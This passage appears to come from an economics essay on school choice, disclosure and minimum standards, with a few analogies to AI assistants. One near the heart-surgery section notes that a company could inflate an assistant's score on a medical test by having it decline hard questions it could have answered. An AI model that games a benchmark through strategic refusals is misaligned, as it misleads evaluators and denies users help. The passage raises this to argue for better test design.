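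|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 s.d. | 0.6 points |
| Higher achievers | 0.00 s.d. | 0.0 points |
| Lower achievers | 0.12 s.d. | 1.5 points |
| Lower achievers who missed the cutoffs for their top two choices | 0.20 s.d. | 2.5 points |

The average effect is small and only marginally distinguishable from zero. The effect in the last row is substantial for pupils who otherwise had about a 25% chance of passing, but these pupils were only a fifth of the sample.

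The flyer made parents' beliefs about tracks more accurate, except for their two favourites. More than 95% of families expected a place at one of those two, so they may have seen little reason to study the rest of the ranking closely or to reconsider their favourites. Nearly a quarter of pupils then missed the cutoffs for both and had to rely on the lower part of their list, which the flyer had improved.

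Timing may also have mattered, because the flyer had more influence on families who were still undecided. Before seeing it, 45% of the higher achievers' families were very certain of their rankings, compared with 33% of the lower achievers' families.

### What families wanted instead

Ainsworth and colleagues used the scores parents gave each track to estimate how much weight they put on its features. An extra point for a curriculum the child would enjoy had a weight of 0.93, compared with 0.34 for an extra point on either exam effectiveness or peer quality. A typical family would therefore give up almost three points of exam effectiveness for one extra point on curriculum.

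Parents still appear to have cared about what a school achieves. When the model also included their beliefs about each track's effect on college and later wages, each of those effects had a weight of about a third, and the weight on passing the exam fell almost to zero. Parents seem to have valued the exam mainly as a step towards college and work.

The researchers then simulated what families would choose if they knew every track's effectiveness. Correct beliefs closed between 11% and 25% of the gap, depending on the pupils' achievement and the model's assumptions. The table shows one version of the simulation.

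| Beliefs about effectiveness | What families care about | Effectiveness passed up |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Everything they care about now | 0.85 s.d. |
| Correct | Everything they care about now | 0.69 s.d. |
| Correct | Effectiveness, curriculum and peers | 0.58 s.d. |
| Correct | Effectiveness and curriculum | 0.46 s.d. |
| Correct | Effectiveness and peers | 0.22 s.d. |

Curriculum and peers together account for 0.58 of the remaining 0.69 s.d. But among lower achievers, peers matter very little, and about half of the remaining gap comes from influences the survey did not measure. Some of these may be real preferences and others habit or chance, so the term "preference" partly covers influences the model cannot explain.

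The simulation may also understate the effect of information. For lower achievers who missed their top two choices, it predicted that fully correct beliefs would produce a gain of at most 0.15 s.d., but the flyer produced a gain of 0.20 s.d. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that information may make parents more confident in their beliefs, or make them care more about effectiveness.

### Report cards for whole villages in Pakistan

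The Romanian researchers visited only about a tenth of the middle schools in each town, so high schools had little reason to respond. In *Report Cards*, Andrabi, Das and Khwaja (2017) informed whole markets instead. They studied 112 villages in Pakistan's Punjab province, where children rarely attend school outside their own village. The average village had about seven schools, three of them private.

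In 2004 the researchers tested third-year primary school pupils. In 56 randomly chosen villages, they gave parents and schools a card with the child's scores and the average score of every school in the village. They also announced that they would repeat the exercise a year later.

After a year, test scores in these villages were 0.11 standard deviations higher than in the others, meaning that children had learned about 42% more. Private schools charged 17% less, and primary enrolment was about 3 percentage points higher. The cards cost about $1 per child, roughly what families saved in fees.

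Few children changed schools as a result, and scores rose just as much among those who stayed. Most of the improvement therefore came from schools teaching their existing pupils better. The response depended on the type of school:

| School | Change in test scores | Change in yearly fees | Change in risk of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, low scores at the start | +0.31 s.d. | No clear change | +12.5 points |
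| Private, high scores at the start | No clear change | −337 rupees (about a quarter) | No clear change |
| Public | +0.09 s.d. | No fees | Rarely close |

The weaker private schools appear to have shortened breaks by about 12 minutes a day to make time for teaching. Parents did not spend more time or money on their children's education, but those with children in public schools and weaker private schools had more contact with teachers. Andrabi and colleagues think pressure from parents explains why public schools improved even though they had no fees to lose.

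It may seem odd that good schools cut their fees after parents learned how good they were. The explanation is a version of Klein and Leffler's premium for honesty. In the model that Andrabi and colleagues use, *D* is the share of parents who would notice a secret cut in quality and leave:

margin needed = (cost of good teaching − cost of bad teaching) × (1 − D)/D

Suppose good teaching costs 400 rupees more per pupil. If half of the parents would notice a cut in teaching quality, the school needs a margin of 400 rupees per pupil to have no incentive to make one. If 80% would notice, it needs only 100. Report cards make quality easier to see, so competition can lower the margin without giving the school a reason to cut quality.

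The cards reported raw scores, not effectiveness, so a school could have improved its average by recruiting stronger pupils, as some New York schools apparently did. Andrabi and colleagues found no evidence of this in the first year. Schools also learned from the cards how they compared with their rivals, which might have led them to improve even without pressure from parents, but this motive would not easily explain why fees fell as scores rose.

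### Letters about teaching and classmates in Los Angeles

Campos ran an experiment in the Los Angeles zones in 2019 and 2021, shortly before families ranked their high schools. Some parents received letters about each school's effectiveness, some about its peer quality, and some about both. A two-minute video explained the difference between the two measures without recommending either.

The experiment also varied how many families at a middle school received letters. In "high-saturation" schools, each family had a 70% chance of receiving each kind of information, so about 9% received neither. In "low-saturation" schools, the chance was 40%, and about 36% received neither. In a third group of schools, no families received letters.

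In high-saturation schools, families picked more effective schools as their first choice, but the average peer quality of their first choices did not change. Families who received no letter changed their choices about as much as those who did, probably because they talked to other parents. In a separate national survey, 70% of parents were more likely to trust or act on a school district's information after discussing it with other parents.

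First choices in low-saturation schools did not change on average. Campos suggests that too few parents there had information to discuss. But almost two thirds of families at those schools had received some kind of letter, so the complete lack of an effect is surprising. This may be partly because some parents already favoured effective schools. Where parents had not already favoured them, choices shifted in both high- and low-saturation schools.

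The content of the letters made surprisingly little difference. Parents who received only information about peer quality also moved towards more effective schools. Corrected beliefs are therefore unlikely to fully explain the shift, especially as parents' errors were small on average. In a 2024 presentation, Campos reported that parents placed schools about half a decile too low on effectiveness and 0.7 deciles too high on peer quality (a decile is a tenth of the district's schools).

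Campos calculates that most of the change came from salience, meaning that the letters and videos led parents to give effectiveness more weight. But the calculation uses only parents' average error, so it may overstate the role of salience. A mother who places one school two deciles too high and another two deciles too low has an average error of zero, but she may rank them in the wrong order. If a letter corrects her, the calculation counts the change as a new priority instead of a corrected belief.

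Children seem to have benefited. Among 2021 applicants from high-saturation schools, English scores three years later were roughly 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, and pupils reported less bullying and greater happiness at school. Among 2019 applicants, college enrolment rose by 4 percentage points, or about a tenth. The 2019 applicants' test scores had not improved, possibly because of the pandemic, and the 2021 applicants had not yet reached college when Campos reported these results.

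The education news site Chalkbeat called the results intriguing but provisional, and noted that most of these families had low incomes. Better-off parents may be harder to persuade. The district now sends information on pupils' progress to all parents.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

In Romania, missing information explains at most about a quarter of the effectiveness that families passed up. Los Angeles has no comparable figure, but information changed even families' first choices there, likely in part because parents had less to give up to choose an effective school. Schools within a Los Angeles zone enrolled similar pupils, whereas the most effective Romanian track often taught subjects the child did not want. The same family could therefore appear to care about effectiveness in Los Angeles but not in Romania.

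If parents lack information, publishing it can help both them and their children. The experiments suggest giving it to most families in a market before they settle on favourites. The Los Angeles experiment also suggests that drawing parents' attention to effectiveness when they are choosing helps, even if they already have a fair idea of which schools are effective.

Publishing schools' effectiveness will do little for families who knowingly want something else, and some of their choices don't need correcting. A girl who chooses a less effective track because she wants to study agriculture has not made a mistake, and she could be worse off if someone overruled her. A preference for able classmates is different, because a school that recruits more able pupils leaves fewer for other schools. Admission by lottery, or funding based on pupils' progress, would give schools less reason to compete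 for able pupils.

People who choose an agreeable AI assistant may have either motive. Someone who takes its confident, friendly tone as a sign of accuracy might switch after seeing reliable test results, but someone who knows it is less accurate and enjoys its company probably would not. A minimum accuracy standard could still protect the second person from bad medical advice, but it would have to be justified by the harm it prevents, since that person has not misunderstood the product.

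## Whether ineffective schools lose pupils and close

Choice could raise the quality of schooling even if no school improved its teaching. Families would leave weak schools, those schools would run out of money and close, and their pupils would move to better ones. But families may stay, a weak school may survive with few pupils, or a closed school's replacement may be just as bad. Researchers can check whether weak schools close and pupils end up in better ones by following schools for a decade or more, as they have in Texas.

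### Texas charter schools from 2001 to 2011

Charter schools get public money, but private organisations run them under a contract with a public authority. Texas passed its charter law in 1995. Its charter schools get state money for each pupil who attends and nothing from local taxes, so they lose income whenever a pupil leaves.

In *Charter School Quality and Parental Decision Making With School Choice*, Hanushek, Kain and colleagues (2005) found that a school's quality affected families' decisions to leave much more at charter schools than at ordinary public schools. One likely reason is that a charter family can change schools without moving house. Poorer charter families responded less to quality than better-off ones, so a weak charter school with mostly poor pupils was under less pressure.

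In *The Evolution of Charter School Quality*, Baude, Casey and colleagues (2018) followed the whole Texas charter sector. They measured each school's value added as the average difference between its pupils' actual scores and the scores predicted from their previous year's scores, family background and discipline record. The table compares charter schools with ordinary Texas public schools in maths, in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

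| Charter schools | Number | Value added in 2001 | Value added in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open in both years | 66 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Closed voluntarily | 27 | −0.60 | – |
| Closed by the regulator | 13 | −0.52 | – |
| Opened after 2001 | 253 | – | −0.15 |

Over the decade, the average charter school gained about 0.25 s.d. in maths and 0.22 s.d. in reading relative to ordinary schools. The table allows a rough breakdown of the maths gain, counting every school equally. Excluding the 40 schools that closed raises the 2001 average from −0.38 to −0.26, a gain of 0.12. Improvement at the surviving schools adds 0.14. The new schools, which were slightly weaker than the survivors, subtract 0.02, for a total of 0.24.

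Closures therefore account for about half of the gain. New schools look more important when compared with the schools that closed, because they were about 0.4 standard deviations better and taught 80% of charter pupils by 2011.

Voluntary closures contributed roughly 0.08 of the 0.12, and the regulator's closures 0.04. Baude and colleagues call the voluntary ones market closures, but parents may not have caused all of them. An operator might give up a charter because it has run out of money or because it expects the state to revoke it. The regulator seems to have chosen its targets well. When the researchers compared charter schools only with the ordinary schools their pupils had come from, the schools that the regulator closed were clearly the worst, at −0.74 s.d. in maths against −0.57 for voluntary closures. The gap was wider in reading (−0.90 against −0.51).

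It is less clear that good operators took market share from bad ones. Most new schools belonged to existing operators, because Texas capped the number of charters in 2001 but made it fairly easy for operators in good standing to add schools. The working paper found little or no evidence that better operators were more likely to expand, although Marcus Casey, one of the researchers, suggested in Equitable Growth's *The evolution of charter school quality in Texas* that successful operators may have been learning what works and repeating it.

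Charter pupils were concentrated in the better charter schools throughout the decade. This pattern seemed to weaken after about 2006, when many new schools opened, but it persisted among schools past their first year. Families would have had difficulty recognising a good new school because it had no results yet.

When pupils leave a bad school, other pupils can also suffer, because large numbers of new arrivals disrupt teaching for everyone. In 2001 about half of charter pupils were new to their school, compared with 18% in ordinary schools, excluding brand-new schools and each school's lowest grade. Baude and colleagues estimate that falling turnover produced about 0.04 standard deviations of the gain in maths.

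After ten years of closures and new openings, the average charter school still added less to its pupils' test scores than the average ordinary school. Ordinary schools were probably improving too, judging by Texas's results in national tests, so charter schools may have improved more than the comparison suggests. Test scores are also an incomplete measure of what a school achieves. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Charter Schools Raise Student Earnings?* describes research by Dobbie and Fryer in which Texas charter schools that raised test scores did not raise their pupils' later earnings.

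### The 2013 closure law

In 2013 the Texas legislature passed a law that requires any charter school to close if it misses academic or financial benchmarks three years in a row, which left less of the decision to parents and officials. According to Education Next's *Texas's Commitment to Quality Pays Off for Charter Students*, 60 charter schools closed in the first year under the new rules, nearly four times the annual rate of the previous three years, when 47 closed in total.

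Nina Rees, who wrote the article, headed the National Alliance for Public Charter Schools, and she gives the law much of the credit for better results. A study by CREDO, a Stanford research centre, found that Texas charter pupils gained the equivalent of 17 more days of reading instruction a year than pupils in district schools, and about the same in maths. Earlier CREDO studies had found charter pupils behind. But the 60 closures came only in the last of the study's three years, so they cannot explain the earlier gains. The count also does not separate schools that taught badly from schools that managed their money badly.

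### Closures across the United States

Harris and Martinez-Pabon (2022), in *Extreme Measures*, estimated closure rates for nearly every regular school in the country between 2014 and 2018. The table's last column shows how many schools would close within ten years if the annual rate stayed the same.

| Type of school | Closures per year | Closed within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public | 0.9% | 9% |
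| Private | 2.9% | 25% |
| Charter | 5.1% | 41% |

The charter figure depends on what counts as a closure. Harris and Martinez-Pabon count any building that stops being a school, even if the staff move elsewhere. The National Alliance counts only organisations that stop running a school, and gets 3.2% a year, or 28% over ten years. Authorities forced changes of staff, management or governance on another 2.0% of charter schools and 0.6% of ordinary public schools each year.

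Low enrolment predicted closure or forced change in every sector, most of all in private schools, which depend on fees. In charter and ordinary public schools, low test scores were the strongest predictor. Slow progress from one grade to the next also predicted closure, but less strongly. Parents' online ratings made little difference except in charter schools. Among schools with similar test scores and enrolment, those with more pupils of colour were more likely to close, perhaps because some communities had less political power to keep their schools open.

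Scores predicted closure better than progress did, which matters because parents or officials who judge schools by scores would close Elmwood, the invented school with weaker pupils but better teaching, before Northgate. The children would lose the more effective school, although its closure would look like a success for accountability.

But the national evidence on quality is thin. Test-score data were missing for 91% of the charter schools that closed, and for all private schools. Harris and Martinez-Pabon also had no record of why any school closed, so it is impossible to tell from their closure rates how much was due to parents' choices and how much to officials' decisions.

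### Milwaukee's voucher schools

Milwaukee's voucher programme, which gives families public money to spend at private schools, began in 1990 and is the longest-running modern one in the United States. Michael Ford and Fredrik Andersson found that about four in ten of the private schools that took part between 1991 and 2015 had failed. This could mean that the market removes bad schools, or that it lets too many of them open. To tell which, we need to know whether the schools that failed were the weak ones.

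Most of the evidence that ineffective schools are more likely to close comes from supporters of school choice. In *The Education Marketplace*, DeAngelis and Flanders (2018) analyzed Milwaukee schools from 2005 to 2016 for the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, which favours vouchers. Among private voucher schools, a maths pass rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 96% lower risk of closure. They found no clear link in ordinary public schools, and concluded that poor academic results put only private schools at risk of closing.

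That 96% rests on nine closures, so the true effect could be much smaller. The estimated risk for public schools was also lower, by 35%, but this could be due to chance. The study used pass rates adjusted for the kinds of pupils each school enrolled, and did not measure how much those pupils had learned since the year before.

DeAngelis and Flanders argue that parents must have closed the weak private schools, since the state may consider only a school's finances when deciding whether it can stay in the programme. The argument is plausible, because a school that loses pupils soon has financial trouble. But parents may have left for reasons other than teaching. *New Study Examines What the Data Say About School Accountability Driven by Parents*, from EdChoice, another organisation that supports vouchers, covers four years of the same programme and finds that enrolment grew at schools with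 fewer emergency calls to the police. Test scores had no clear effect on growth. Safer schools also tended to have better scores, so parents who chose for safety often got better teaching.

EdChoice also separated schools that the state removed from schools that left voluntarily. The state's removals fell heavily on low-scoring schools and included no high-scoring ones. Schools with middling scores were the most likely to leave voluntarily. In this study, the weakest schools left mainly because officials removed them, though mostly on financial grounds. A private school that leaves the programme may also stay open, because it can still teach fee-paying pupils.

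The schools that replace closed ones matter as much as the closures. DeAngelis and Flanders found that pass rates were about 24% higher in voucher schools that had opened since 2013 than in older ones, possibly because larger and more experienced operators had joined. Newer charter and ordinary public schools did much worse than older ones. These are simple averages, and the new public schools may have taken in more disadvantaged pupils when older schools merged or closed.

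### Louisiana, where vouchers lowered scores

In 2012 Louisiana extended its voucher programme statewide, for children from low- and middle-income families at public schools the state had graded poorly. Private schools with more applicants than places admitted pupils by lottery. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters compared lottery winners with losers in *Free to Choose* (2018). Attending a voucher school for a year lowered maths scores by 0.4 standard deviations and made a failing score in maths 50% more likely. A fall of that size takes a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Scores in other subjects fell too.

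Jonathan Mills and Patrick Wolf followed the pupils for longer. After three years the voucher pupils seemed to have caught up, as the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. After four years their maths scores were again clearly lower. Later work with Heidi Erickson found no clear effect on whether pupils went to college, so the harm to scores may not have extended to every later outcome.

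Many of the private schools that joined the voucher programme had already been losing fee-paying pupils quickly, and some might soon have closed. The vouchers brought them new pupils and public money, so a programme meant to increase competition may have protected weak schools from it.

Some supporters of vouchers blame the programme's rules. Participating schools had to accept the voucher as full payment, admit voucher pupils without selecting them, and give them the state tests. Good schools that were already full had little reason to accept these terms, unlike schools that needed the money because they had empty places. DeAngelis and Flanders cite four studies in which private schools with lower fees, falling enrolment or worse reviews were more likely to join voucher programmes. In Milwaukee, each extra point in a school's online rating was associated with a roughly 15% lower chance of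 taking part.

The pattern fits the argument, but it does not show that regulation caused it, because a school whose fees are higher than the voucher loses money on each voucher pupil even if there is little paperwork. Milwaukee is also hard to reconcile with this view, since its programme was the most heavily regulated in the country in a 2013 ranking, yet two lottery-based studies had found that it raised test scores. However, those studies date from the 1990s, before the state added several of the rules.

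Even if the rules kept good schools out, that would not explain why families wanted the weak ones. Every family in the Louisiana lottery had applied to a private school and could have stayed in a public school for free. Some may have wanted a religious education or a safer building, and others may have assumed that a private school would teach better. DeMatthews, Hart and Knight (2025), in *Taxpayer-Funded Private School Vouchers and Market Failure*, argue that the market itself is to blame, because parents cannot easily compare private schools that have different aims and report results in different ways. A common test would make comparison easier, but compulsory state tests are among the rules that supporters of lighter regulation think drive good schools away.

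### How quickly weak schools disappear

Parents' choices seem to remove weak schools slowly. In DeAngelis and Flanders' larger estimate, a voucher school whose maths pass rate was one standard deviation higher gained about 13 more pupils the following year. If a weak school of average size, with 262 pupils, lost 13 a year, it would take ten years to lose half of them, long enough for a child to go from first grade to tenth. A small school would run short of money sooner, which fits the finding that low enrolment predicts closure.

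Texas's three-year limit is much faster, though three years is still as long as pupils typically spend in middle school. The speed makes a good measure of quality more important, because a school closed by mistake has no time to prove its worth. Harris and Martinez-Pabon cite several studies in which pupils from closed schools did better if they moved to more effective ones, so closing a weak school does not automatically help its pupils.

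The evidence from Texas and Milwaukee suggests that parents put financial pressure on schools, for reasons only partly related to teaching, and that officials closed some of the worst schools that survived it. In New York, parents choosing between schools with equally strong pupils did not favour the more effective ones, so they would probably have exerted less of this pressure.

A weak AI assistant may stay on the market even after many of its users have left. A school with too few pupils cannot pay for its building and teachers, but a company can keep a weak assistant running by renting a model from another firm or by covering its costs with profits from other products. Investors can also fund the assistant while it loses customers, much as vouchers kept struggling schools open in Louisiana.

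## Public grades and minimum standards in restaurants, hospitals, child care and licensed trades

Texas relied on both parents and officials to remove weak charter schools. In many other fields, governments can likewise disclose quality and rely on customers to avoid weak providers, or have officials enforce minimum standards. Economists have measured the effects of disclosure in restaurants and heart surgery, and of minimum standards in child care, home repairs and midwifery.

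### Grade cards in Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three evenings in a row. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, starting in January 1998. The county already inspected every restaurant, but customers had no easy way to see the results.

An inspector starts at 100 and subtracts points for each fault, such as five for food kept at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card shows the score itself. As a minimum standard, the county closed any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation.

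Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that compulsory grade cards raised the average hygiene score by 4.4 points, or about 5%, after allowing for two changes in the scoring rules. They also used confidential tax records to track each restaurant's revenue, which did not respond to changes in its hygiene before the cards. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, those with a B 0.7% more, and those with a C 1% less. For a restaurant with the average revenue of $260,000, an A brought in nearly an extra $15,000 a year.

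Customers could now see differences in quality and acted on them, so restaurants earned more by improving. But inspectors also changed their behaviour. Scores followed a smooth curve before the cards came in and spiked at exactly 90 afterwards. Jin and Leslie think the spike is more plausibly explained by inspectors overlooking a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short than by owners aiming for the lowest possible A. Part of the 4.4 points therefore probably reflects lenient marking.

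Some cities in the county did not at first require restaurants to post their grades, so a restaurant there could hide a bad one. Customers seem not to have punished this, since restaurants with an A, a B, a C or no card had statistically indistinguishable changes in revenue. In the theory of unravelling, buyers assume the worst about a seller who does not disclose quality. Jin and Leslie suggest that these diners had heard on the news that cards were compulsory, and took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not yet visited. Hygiene scores still rose by 3.25 points in these cities, though owners may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

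Where customers see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with others. An alert shown only for restaurants with serious violations reduced purchase intentions for those restaurants by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert became less likely to get a second.

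### Did fewer people fall ill?

Higher scores could reflect more lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that people nearly always catch from food. In 1998 these admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using their full model, they estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced these admissions by 20%.

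This finding became one of the best known in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had also accepted the finding, and began to doubt it only while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle.

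Jin and Leslie's data on illness began in 1995. Ho and colleagues looked at earlier years and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before then. Investigators traced much of it to contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers introduced strict safety measures, including testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County, which began grading restaurants in 1998, and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade them.

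| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the first year of grading in Los Angeles, cases fell by about 20% there and by about 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998, and found a benefit of about the same size. None of those counties had changed its grading, so the method must have been measuring something else.

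The original model also contained a statistical mistake. It compared food-related illnesses with other digestive illnesses on the false assumption that the two had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The next table shows how admissions changed after 1997, on a logarithmic scale where −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

| Admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 |
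| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 |

The figures for the two areas are almost identical, so the estimated effect of grading should be about zero, and a correctly specified model gives 0.02. The original model replaces both figures for the rest of Southern California with their average, −0.05. This makes food-related admissions appear to have fallen much more in Los Angeles than elsewhere, and other digestive admissions appear to have risen much more. These errors produce an estimate of −0.28, which would mean the cards had prevented about a quarter of food-related admissions.

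Correcting the mistake removed only part of the effect when the comparison was all of California. The remaining effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero once Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen clearly relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles. But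 illness fell everywhere at the same time, and had been falling since 1994.

The cards may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles had only about 300 to 430 food-related admissions a year by Jin and Leslie's count, so one outbreak can hide the effect of a policy. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so the evidence that grades influenced customers still stands. Nobody has shown that the grades made customers safer.

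Grades can also mislead if inspectors disagree. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. Inspectors in New York differed so much that the letter grade in the window was unreliable, and the grading system distorted how the city used its enforcement staff.

### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

A surgeon can improve a mortality score by turning away high-risk patients, an option restaurants don't have with hygiene scores. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a blood vessel around a blocked artery. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

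Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but statisticians can adjust only for what the records contain. Suppose that 200 patients have the same recorded condition and a predicted death rate of 4%. Half have a mild form and half a severe one. The surgeon can tell which is which, but the records don't show it.

Among a weaker surgeon's patients, 3% of mild cases and 9% of severe ones die, compared with 2% and 6% for a better surgeon. Among severe patients who get only drugs, 14% die. The score is deaths after surgery divided by the number predicted, so lower is better.

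| Surgeon | Operations | Predicted deaths | Deaths after surgery | Score | Deaths among all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, accepts everyone | 200 | 8 | 12 | 1.50 | 12 |
| Weaker, refuses severe cases | 100 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 17 |
| Better, accepts everyone | 200 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 8 |

The weaker surgeon refuses the severe cases, which halves their score and ranks them above the better surgeon, even though five more patients die. The better surgeon has the same incentive, because operating only on mild cases would lower their own score to 0.50.

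Refusing patients can also save lives. If the better surgeon operates on the 100 severe patients whom the weaker one turned away, six of them die instead of nine. So the effect of a report card depends on where the refused patients go, which researchers cannot learn by studying only people who had surgery.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following all elderly patients on Medicare (US public health insurance for older people) who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over which patients arrive with one. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the previous year.

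After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states became healthier on this measure, by about 2% to 5% relative to other states, but heart attack patients as a group did not. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from about 13%, but the whole increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before. These healthier patients gained no measurable benefit from the extra operations. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, which widen the artery from inside. Both groups waited longer for treatment.

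Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose by about 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, though not clearly in the other. Hospital spending rose for both sicker and healthier patients.

Some sick patients seemed to reach better hospitals. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough stand-in for high quality, took in more severely ill heart attack patients after the report cards. In the short run, the gain from this sorting was too small to offset the harm.

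Earlier studies had found that New York's report cards dramatically improved surgery. Dranove and colleagues also found an improvement when they looked only at patients who had a bypass. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, which they attribute to surgeons choosing healthier patients.

The study covers only the first few years, and weak surgeons may later have improved or given up the operation. The evidence of harm is also firmer than the evidence of how it came about. When the researchers accounted for the possibility that New York and Pennsylvania had followed their own trend all along, the changes in treatment disappeared, but the worse outcomes and higher spending remained.

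Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation. A hospital scored on all its heart attack patients gains nothing by refusing to operate on the worst cases. Similarly, if a medical test for AI assistants counts only the questions they answer, a company can raise its assistant's score by making it decline hard ones. The test should also count questions the assistant declined but could have helped with.

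### Staff ratios in child care

Parents cannot watch what happens at a child-care centre during the day, and a one-year-old cannot tell them. American states therefore set minimum standards for these centres, such as a maximum number of children per carer and a minimum level of education for the director.

Limits on the number of infants per carer are expensive because staff pay is a large part of the cost of care. Suppose a carer earns $40,000 a year. Her pay comes to $8,000 per child if she looks after five infants, and $10,000 if the state lowers the limit to four. Each child then gets more of her time, but some parents cannot afford the extra $2,000.

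In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011), V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao followed centres and local markets over time as states changed their rules. Simply comparing strict states with lenient ones would mislead, because they may also differ in wealth or in what parents want. Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones. Allowing one fewer infant per carer cut the number of centres by roughly a tenth.

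Families in richer areas could pay for the better care that the rules required. In poorer areas more centres closed, and some of the families who had used them may have turned to relatives or to informal carers whom nobody inspects. Average quality among the surviving centres can therefore rise while some children end up in worse care, just as bypass patients in New York did better while heart attack patients did worse.

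A study by Thomas and Gorry, cited in the Cato Institute's *Empowering the New American Worker* (2022), estimated that letting each carer look after one more child lowered the price of centre care by 9% to 20%. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, concludes that strict staffing ratios do little for quality. Hotz and Xiao's results are more favourable to regulation, at least for richer areas.

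Information alone has not done better in child care. Jin and Leslie cite a 1998 study by Chipty and Witte of referral agencies, which give parents free information about the quality and prices of local centres. The study found no difference in the quality of care between areas with and without an agency. But parents had to seek out an agency, whereas diners could see a restaurant's grade card in its window.

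### Licences for home repairs

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin, Bradley Larsen and Erik Brynjolfsson studied a large online platform for home services such as plumbing and electrical work. Tradespeople could submit proof of their licence, and once the platform's staff had checked it, customers saw a notice that the licence was verified. The check took time, so the researchers could compare customers' choices just before and just after the notice appeared, when the tradesperson's skill was the same but customers had more information.

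Reviews and prices affected whether customers hired someone, but the notice made no clear difference. In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for work on their homes, very few mentioned licences among their reasons for choosing a provider. Some customers on the platform may have cared about licences but learned nothing from the notice because they assumed that every provider there was licensed.

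Farronato and colleagues also compared stricter and looser licensing rules across states and trades. Stricter rules were associated with fewer competing offers and higher prices, but not with better reviews or with customers returning to the platform more often. This fits Leland's warning that a profession may use standards to restrict supply.

However, satisfaction is a poor test of a standard for credence goods. A customer can tell whether the lights come on, but not whether the cable behind the wall will overheat in ten years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict licence halves the number of dangerous wiring jobs from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. Even if every customer with dangerous wiring discovered it at once and gave one star instead of five, the average rating would rise by only 0.004 stars, while every customer would notice the higher price. The study is good evidence that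 licences did not improve what customers could see, such as punctuality and tidy work, but it is weak evidence about hidden dangers.

### Midwives in the early twentieth century

Deaths are a better test, and in at least one case they give a more favourable picture of licensing. At the start of the twentieth century, between six and nine American women died for every 1,000 births. Midwives, many with no formal training, attended a large share of births. States and cities began licensing midwives at different times and with different requirements.

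In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), D. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees used these differences to study the years from 1900 to 1940. They found that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by about 7%, which would mean roughly 40 to 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 births at the death rates of the time. Licensing may also have slightly reduced deaths among non-white infants. The link is not certain, because places that adopted licensing might have been improving public health in other ways at the same time, but a coincidence is less likely because the laws took effect at different times.

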